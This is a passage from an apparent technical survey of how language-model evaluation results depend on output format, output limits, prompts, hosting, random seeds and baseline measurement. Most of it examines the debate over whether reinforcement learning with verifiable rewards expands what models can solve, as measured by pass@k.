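Will Kurt of .txt, which sells software for structured output, published a rebuttal titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt showed that one of the JSON prompts for Last Letter told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt with a worked example and gave it to Llama-3-8B with and without constrained decoding. The model scored 77% with the constraint and 73% without it. The difference was six questions out of 150, too few to establish that the constraint helps, but there was no sign of the large loss that Tam and colleagues had reported.

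Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced the rebuttal's results for Llama-3-8B and then tested GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's free-form and structured answers scored about the same on the math problems and Last Letter. On Shuffled Objects, it scored 95% in free form and 90% when its output had to follow a JSON schema, which specifies the fields. With three worked examples added to each prompt, it scored 93% in free form and 66% with the schema. The prompts criticized in the rebuttal were flawed, but fixing them did not remove the loss for every model and task.

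### Where newer models lose accuracy

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, requiring replies in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. If a reply didn't parse, they searched its text for the answer. For mathematics, a language model judged whether the answer was equivalent to the reference answer.

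| Condition | Replies in a valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | no format required | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Same request, with the format enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Enforcing the format made far more replies valid but did not raise accuracy. Unreadable answers therefore can't explain most of the loss, which had already appeared when the prompt only asked for a format. Asking for a format also made the models write less. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs of replies, the structured reply was shorter than the free-form one, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length had changed most. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy.

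Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy on average when asked for a specific format. But enforcing XML reduced GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on MATH-500 by 59 points. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, seem to contradict these results with a proof that constrained decoding cannot reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and has a 60% chance of writing the right answer, a 15% chance of writing a wrong one and a 25% chance of breaking the format. If the decoder blocks the invalid outputs and the other chances grow in proportion, the right answer's chance becomes 0.60/0.75, or 80%. For an answer of several tokens, the general formula is

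P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the probability the model gives to permitted tokens at step t of the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the result.

The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that the reasoning before the answer is the same in both cases. The second assumption excludes the loss Lee and colleagues measured, which occurs because asking for a format changes the reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and constrained only the answer, Qwen3.5-9B's score on Last Letter rose from 86.8% to 89.9%. When the model had to reason inside a JSON field, it averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts and runs. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that ordinary constrained decoding scored lower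 than methods that let the model reason freely first, though the gap was smaller on larger and newer models.

### When the format uses up the output limit

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no loss in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but it lost 36 points in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). Fan used 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection and a 1,774-character JSON schema with separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach, checked steps and answer. As a control, Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose.

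| Condition | Haiku 4.5's accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 88.7% | 0% |
| Detailed prose | 80.7% | not reported |
| JSON, limit of 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON, limit of 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

Most of the loss came from the output limit. With the larger limit, JSON scored slightly higher than the prose control, although a larger limit might have raised the prose score too. A simpler schema with one reasoning field scored 90.3% in a separate set of runs, which fits Lee and colleagues' result with simple schemas.

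GPT-4o-mini's score also fell, from 62% to 34%, but none of its replies were cut off. Quadrupling the limit raised its score only to 36%, so the long schema probably did interfere with its reasoning. Fan argues that a format harms models with little capacity to spare and leaves stronger ones unaffected. The evidence that stronger models are unaffected is less secure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the long schema in one set of runs, then 60% and 63% in later ones. Fan attributes the drop to the service that hosts the model, because the model's scores under the other conditions stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 AIME problems in JSON than in free form, a difference that chance could explain.

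Output limits were also central to a dispute about *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move. Their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks, and they began to use fewer reasoning tokens as they approached that number. The researchers took this collapse as evidence of a fundamental limit in the models' reasoning.

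Critics replied that the test had demanded impossible outputs. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767. At roughly ten tokens per move, the list would take over 300,000 tokens, and the models were limited to 64,000. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, with the model Claude Opus credited as co-author, also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The models still got zero for failing to solve these. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the Hanoi moves for 15 disks, they could write one. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

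These criticisms invalidate the results on the largest puzzles but do not explain the failures on smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell to about zero at ten disks, where listing the 1,023 moves takes only around 10,000 tokens. It also failed river crossings with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. A model can show that it knows the method by writing a program, but listing the moves also requires it to carry out the method without error.

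As with exact match on long answers, all-or-nothing scoring can make a low error rate per move look like a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would solve the Tower of Hanoi with four disks (15 moves) 86% of the time, with seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time, and with ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, tested long execution without requiring one very long answer. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, they named words whose numbers the model had to add to a running total. The models didn't need to devise a plan, and the researchers counted format failures separately from wrong totals. Models that were nearly perfect on the first step still became less accurate over many turns. They also made more mistakes when the researchers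 inserted errors into the record of their earlier answers, although models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this. Models can therefore fail at long tasks for reasons other than format or output limits. However, larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, which is evidence against a fixed limit on reasoning.

### Whether format compliance belongs in the score

A correct answer in the wrong format is useless to a program that has to read it. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FIREBENCH*, therefore treat format compliance as a capability in its own right. Most of them work at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for business customers. Their benchmark has 2,470 tasks of the kind these customers set, and tests question answering under 21 format constraints, from JSON to deliberately unusual delimiters. It scores formatting separately from five other skills, including sorting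 the rows of a table.

| Model | Format | Ranking table rows | Average of all six skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.9% | 32.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Medium Thinking | 62.2% | 93.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 65.6% | 38.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 39.9% | 76.0% | 66.6% |

These results support scoring format separately. GPT-4.1 had the best format score of the 11 models but ranked fewer than a third of the tables correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models do poorly with unusual formats because their training covers only a few common ones.

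The same results are also a reason to keep formatting out of a reasoning score. The two Qwen models have almost the same average, but one is much better at formatting and the other at ranking. A strict accuracy score similarly combines formatting and correctness, because it equals the share of answers that are readable multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. A score of 45% could mean that half the answers are readable and 90% of those are right, or that 90% are readable and half of those are right. The first model needs better formatting, while the second needs to improve at the task.

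A developer can also improve format compliance without changing the model. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%. A company that plans to run a model without constrained decoding needs the strict score, which measures how often the whole system will work. To compare models' reasoning, the company needs the accuracy of the answers regardless of format, with format compliance reported alongside.

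### Prompts, tools and hosting services

Changing the prompt can also change a score, even when the format stays the same. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points on four science and general-knowledge benchmarks, and that the direction depended on the type of task. A prompt that helps on one benchmark may therefore not help on another.

Tools can matter much more. Without them, o4-mini's score on MatSciBench fell by nearly half. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* gives a similar case on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4%, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with tools and several parallel attempts, scored 57.2%. Leaderboards listed both results as "GPT-5.5". The higher score is useful to someone who can buy the full system, but the 15.8-point difference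 does not come from a better model.

Epoch AI found that AI developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores matched those from independent runs, even though evaluators use different prompts and temperatures.

The service that hosts an open-weight model can matter more than the prompt. Epoch AI ran the same models on GPQA-Diamond through several providers and got different scores. Some providers cut replies short or returned empty ones, and others rejected requests when too many arrived at once. The test counted all of these as wrong answers. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high levels. The developer Minimax reported a 23-point gap on τ-bench between its own API and a widely used standard one.

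An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and the top models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more of each than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

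An error that affects all models alike may not change their ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking barely changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96). The original scores understated what some agents could do but were still a good guide to which were better.

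### Running the same test again

Scores can vary even when only the random seed changes. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each with different seeds. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points, scores varied by as much as 15 points.

One of those models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so a researcher who ran the model twice could easily mistake chance for an improvement. Averaging ten runs for each score in the comparison reduces that standard deviation to about 2 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

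Some published gains disappeared on retesting. The OpenRS developers had trained three models further from the same DeepSeek model and reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on mathematics tests. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none was significantly better than the DeepSeek model.

Scores also varied with hardware, and the same model's average on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Evaluation software may matter too, but the evidence is weaker. One 7B model scored 22.2% with one software package and 17.7% with another, while the small DeepSeek model scored 26.6% with both. Each score is an average of only three runs, so chance could explain the 4.5-point gap.

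Extra runs don't add questions, so a model may still do well partly because the questions happen to suit it. The problem is worst at the top of a leaderboard, because the model with the highest of many uncertain scores has probably been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this effect on 14 public leaderboards. On a 50-task test of instruction following, correcting for it lowered the leader's score by 3.9 points, and 19 of the 81 models shared the lead after allowing for uncertainty. SWE-bench Verified has ten times as many tasks, but 13 of its 173 models still shared the lead. Only two of the 14 leaderboards had a single leader.

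## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, the most common method, the model generates a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

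After reinforcement learning, a model usually scores higher than its base model on a single attempt. But it learns only from problems it already solves at least occasionally, so the training may have made it more reliable without adding any new ability. Researchers have compared the two models' pass@k to find out, but the answer changes with k.

### Where the base model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and six tests ranging from GSM8K's word problems to AIME 2024. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6. They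 drew 128 samples per problem on most of the larger mathematics tests and 1,024 on the small, hard ones.

At k = 1, the trained models scored higher, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them. The pattern was similar on programming and image problems.

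The curves cross because a large k gives most of the weight to problems that a model rarely solves. After training, the number of Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on almost every attempt rose, but so did the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Some of the base model's rare successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each had 25 such problems. The base model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. Each model had six hard problems whose solutions they could judge. The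 base model had a valid solution to five of its six, and the trained model to four.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. They argue that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can add new reasoning, because a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k.

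The crossover appears less consistently in their own controlled experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
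| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on both tests, while pass@256 had barely changed. Most of the drop in pass@k at large k came later, when pass@1 was rising slowly. The researchers also trained the model with five other algorithms. All six models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three of them did so on Omni-MATH. These results are more consistent with continued training gradually narrowing the range of problems the model can solve than with the base model setting a fixed limit.

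### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models too much credit for guesses, since a model can reach a short numeric answer through faulty steps. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if the final answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are both correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution's reasoning several times.

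Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed much less on MATH-500 and AMC23, another school contest, and training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers are too different from the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

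Their AIME result is hard to reconcile with the valid solutions that Yue and colleagues found by hand. But the two groups read solutions from different models, and Yue and colleagues had removed the problems that were easiest to guess. Six problems are also too few to show how common guessing is. A model judge might also reject a valid solution because it skips steps, which would lower the score of whichever model writes out fewer of them. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some cases where the judge had rejected all of a model's few correct answers, and agreed that the reasoning contained serious errors.

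Lucky guesses cannot explain the disagreement over programming, because a solution has to pass unit tests. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on code. Wen and colleagues used the same metric on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that the trained model AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of the benchmark, up to k = 1,024. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead, and its advantage at large k came entirely from the medium and hard problems. Both started from a distilled model, but so did one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested, so the opposite results probably reflect differences in how developers trained the models.

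### Counting only the problems a model solves reliably

Another way to discount lucky guesses is to require a minimum success rate. Dragoi and colleagues proposed Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five RLVR methods and tested it on five kinds of mathematics problem from the OMEGA benchmark. The test problems differed systematically from the training problems.

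| Training method | Pass@1 | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

Every trained model beat the starting model at both thresholds, but the ranking of the training methods changed between them. GSPO was the weakest of the five at the 20% threshold and the second best at 80%. On a separate set of integration problems, GRPO scored highest at the 20% threshold (66.0%, against 62.0% for KL-Cov), while KL-Cov scored highest at 80% (56.3%, against 48.7% for GRPO). A developer who wants a dependable model could therefore choose a different method from a developer who plans to sample many answers and check them.

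On OMEGA's probability problems, the starting model had by far the highest pass@k at large k. But its lead came from problems it solved less than about 1% of the time, and its coverage fell sharply when only problems solved at least 2.5% of the time were counted. When a test has only a few dozen possible answers, a success rate this low is no better than guessing.

A threshold of 20% also gives no credit for rare but valid solutions, which are still useful to someone with a proof checker. Cover@τ does not check the reasoning either, so a model that reliably reaches the right answer by a faulty method still gets full credit.

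### Problems gained and lost during training

When a model's pass@256 falls, it has lost more problems than it gained, but it may still solve some that it couldn't before. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before.

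They trace the losses to the problems that training concentrates on. If the model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, so that it typically gets about one of its eight training attempts right, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's most common solutions more common. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% of the training at the start to 64.3% by the end.

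One success in eight attempts is weak evidence of such a high success rate. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 on that problem is 72%, which leaves room to improve. But an experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues supports the general argument. When they trained only on problems with no successes in the eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

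Between epochs 5 and 20 of ordinary training, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This is some of the best evidence that RLVR can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Both versions had already trained for several epochs, so the base model's trouble with answer formats cannot explain the drop.

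Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar conflict between hard and easy problems. In a small experiment, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, then continued training with GRPO. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but with more training the network forgot the common digits and pass@k fell. They saw the same trade-off in language models. Hard problems did most to expand what a model could solve, but prolonged training on them hurt performance on easy ones. This could explain why RLVR expands coverage mainly on unfamiliar tasks, where a model has little to forget.

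*ProRL*, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged training broadened coverage. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training newer models narrowed coverage in some cases and broadened it in others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, even though its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of its coverage change on the programming benchmark CodeContests.

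Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods that the two Qwen models used on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question from each. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its responses used a method found in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search.

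The 12.7% does not show that those methods were new to the model. If a base model uses a method in 5% of its responses, there is a 44% chance that it won't use it in any of 16 responses. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the training created new methods. They show mathematically that it could raise or lower coverage just by changing how often a model chooses each existing method. For example, a model that picks the only working method for a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts. If training raises that rate to once in 100, the model is almost certain to solve the puzzle in the same number of attempts.

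On long problems, the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one becomes less clear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently. It has about a 2% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model has about a 21% chance of solving it on a single attempt. Training has then made the model able to solve problems it almost never solved before, without teaching it any new kind of step.

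A teacher can also help with problems that the model fails on every attempt. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that training on such problems with a teacher's guidance improved pass@k at every k up to 256. However, the guidance may give the model knowledge it lacked, so this result does not show what RLVR can do alone.

Most studies report only total scores, which hide this turnover. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not. Some problems will appear to be gained or lost in these counts even if the model has not changed, because a model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it can solve.

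### Training directly for pass@k

If RLVR raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k, a developer could instead reward the model for getting at least one of k answers right. *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (2025) shows that this changes how much each problem counts in training, but not the direction of its gradient. The gradient of pass@k on a problem is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's success rate on that problem. With k = 8, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time counts about 89 times as much as one it solves half the time. The model still learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because none of its samples earns a reward. The paper therefore recommends using pass@k to diagnose how widely a model explores, and advises against using it as a training objective.

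The change in weights can also make single answers worse. In *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study a trade-off reported in several earlier papers, in which training for pass@k raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. They attribute this to interference between prompts, where an update that helps with one problem harms performance on another. The loss matters to companies that can make only one attempt per request.

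Other changes to training aim to preserve both single-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) look for parameter values at which the reward stays high even if those values shift slightly. They report higher pass@256 on mathematics with no loss of single-attempt accuracy. If such methods work widely, the narrowing is a side effect of common training methods, and developers can reduce it.

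### Agents that use tools

An agent can use the results of one search to choose the next, which a model without tools cannot do however many times it tries. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. They estimate it by running n attempts at each T, counting the successes, and applying the usual pass@k formula.

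The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one with GRPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. For each question, the agents could search ten paragraphs. "Comparison" questions need two independent searches. "Bridge" questions, such as "What nationality is the director of this film?", need a second search that depends on the result of the first. As a control, the researchers included problems from MATH-500, which neither version had trained on and which the agents had to solve without tools.

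The table shows how many problems were solved at least once in 64 attempts. Agents with a search tool could make up to five searches per attempt. The table also includes the two lists that Yue and colleagues published, one of which covers about 50 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Study and test | Solved before RLVR | Gained | Lost | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 23 of 30 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
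| Yue and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 23 of about 50 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Zhai and colleagues, MATH-500 | 84 of 100 | 3 | 3 | 84 |
| Zhai and colleagues, comparison questions | 82 of 100 | 5 | 1 | 86 |
| Zhai and colleagues, bridge questions | 77 of 100 | 5 | 1 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. The starting model was slightly ahead on a single attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained agent overtook it at about k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on tasks that require a sequence of dependent searches.

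The counts are too small to establish this. If each problem that only one of the models solved were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The control also shows how large a difference can arise where the researchers expected none. The fine-tuned version solved 89 of the MATH-500 problems, including all those the starting model solved and five more, and Zhai and colleagues treat the small differences on that test as no effect.

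The comparison between the two training methods is stronger. The GRPO agent solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned agent did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned agent solved. Fine-tuning also reduced the variety of searches. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the fine-tuned agent used about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the GRPO agent.

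As T increased, the GRPO agent's score on bridge questions levelled off after two rounds of search, as the starting model's did, so it had not learned to use longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues conclude that it had become more likely to choose search strategies and reasoning that the starting model already used occasionally. The experiment used one small model and one search tool, so agents with more tools or longer tasks might behave differently.

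### Weak starting scores

Reports can overstate the gain from reinforcement learning by understating the starting model's score. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for their starting models than official releases or standardized evaluations had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured score. They suspected that the low starting scores came from incorrect answer formats, poor extraction of answers, unsuitable temperatures and short output limits.

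One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was right. It reported that the model scored about 49% on MATH-500 before this training. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model on the same test, while the SimpleRL-Zoo project reported 63.6% and *Absolute Zero* 64.8%.

| Reward in *Spurious Rewards* | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
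|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 16.4 points | about 65% | about 1 point |
| Random | 21.4 points | about 70% | about 6 points |
| Answer matches an incorrect label | 24.6 points | about 74% | about 9 points |
| Correct answer | 28.8 points | about 78% | about 13 points |

The first reward required only that the model put an answer in a box, right or wrong. Training with this reward brought the model to about the score that others had measured for it without any training. One would expect this if the gain came mainly from learning to present answers properly, much like the format gain that Lyu measured on multiple-choice tests.

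The last column is only a rough correction because it compares scores from different test set-ups. A better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, which would make the gain larger than the column shows. To find out, researchers would have to run both models under the same conditions. Chandak and colleagues ask developers to release their trained models and individual outputs so that others can do this.

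With random rewards, the model still scored about 6 points above the higher baseline, so a low starting score may not fully explain the gain. The test problems may also have been in the Qwen model's training data. *Spurious Rewards* reported that its misleading rewards often failed with Llama and OLMo models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, and found that only accurate rewards improved performance consistently.

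*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds two more reasons why reported gains can be too large. Researchers sometimes give the trained model a larger sampling budget than the baseline. Training can also make a model answer questions it would previously have declined. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions and gets 60% of those right scores 42%. If training makes it answer every question and it gets half right, its score rises to 50%, even though a smaller share of its answers is correct.

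### Whether a base model is trying to answer

A base model has learned only to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an attempt to answer it correctly. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake. A base model trained on such text might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A grader would mark this as a failure of reasoning, even though the model did what it was trained to do. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that a base model's errors are poor evidence about its ability to reason.

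This problem affects pass@1 more than pass@k. Suppose only 40% of a base model's outputs are real attempts at a problem, and 5% of those attempts are correct. If training makes every output a real attempt but improves nothing else, pass@1 rises from 2% to 5%. At k = 256, the base model would score 99.4% and the trained model almost exactly 100%. A model that has only learned to follow instructions can therefore show a large gain at k = 1 that disappears at large k.

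Outputs that are not attempts at the problem lower the base model's score at every k, so they cannot explain why base models overtake trained ones. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and they note that such models often produce badly formatted or meaningless text without them. Worked examples might have reduced the trained models' lead at k = 1 and made the curves cross at a smaller k. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by starting from a model that already follows instructions, as Dragoi, Zhai and their colleagues did.

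### Which claims depend on the metric

RLVR usually makes a model more likely to answer correctly on tasks similar to its training problems. The improvement appears in pass@1 and at both of Dragoi and colleagues' reliability thresholds, and Wen and colleagues found it on AIME when they also required correct reasoning. The size of the improvement is much less certain because it depends on how well the researchers tested the starting model.

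The claim that base models can solve more problems than models trained with reinforcement learning depends on a metric that gives almost full credit for rare successes. The claim failed on AIME when Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning. But Yue and colleagues also found the effect on code, so guessing alone does not explain it. The loss of rare solutions is a real drawback of training for someone with a reliable verifier and a large sampling budget, but it hardly matters to someone who will use the first answer.

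RLVR has sometimes taken a model beyond its base model at the sampling budgets researchers have tested, as on BoxNet and in some of the programming results. With unlimited samples, no one could test the claim that RLVR never does this, since even random text would eventually include a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A useful claim about what a base model can solve therefore has to state the number of attempts.

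Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. *Tsinghua paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a rough check on larger ones, OpenAI's GPT-4 and its later reasoning model o1. It compared the length of the tasks each could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. From GPT-4 to o1, this length grew 7.8-fold with one attempt, from 5 to 39 minutes, and 6.3-fold with eight, from 24 to 151 minutes. These increases are much closer than they should be if o1 had only become more reliable at tasks GPT-4 could already do. The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show how much of the growth came from it.

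## Pairwise win rates decided by model judges

For open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, evaluators often give two models the same prompt and ask a model judge which output is better. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. This rate depends on the model, its opponent, the judge and how ties are counted.

### From verdicts to a percentage

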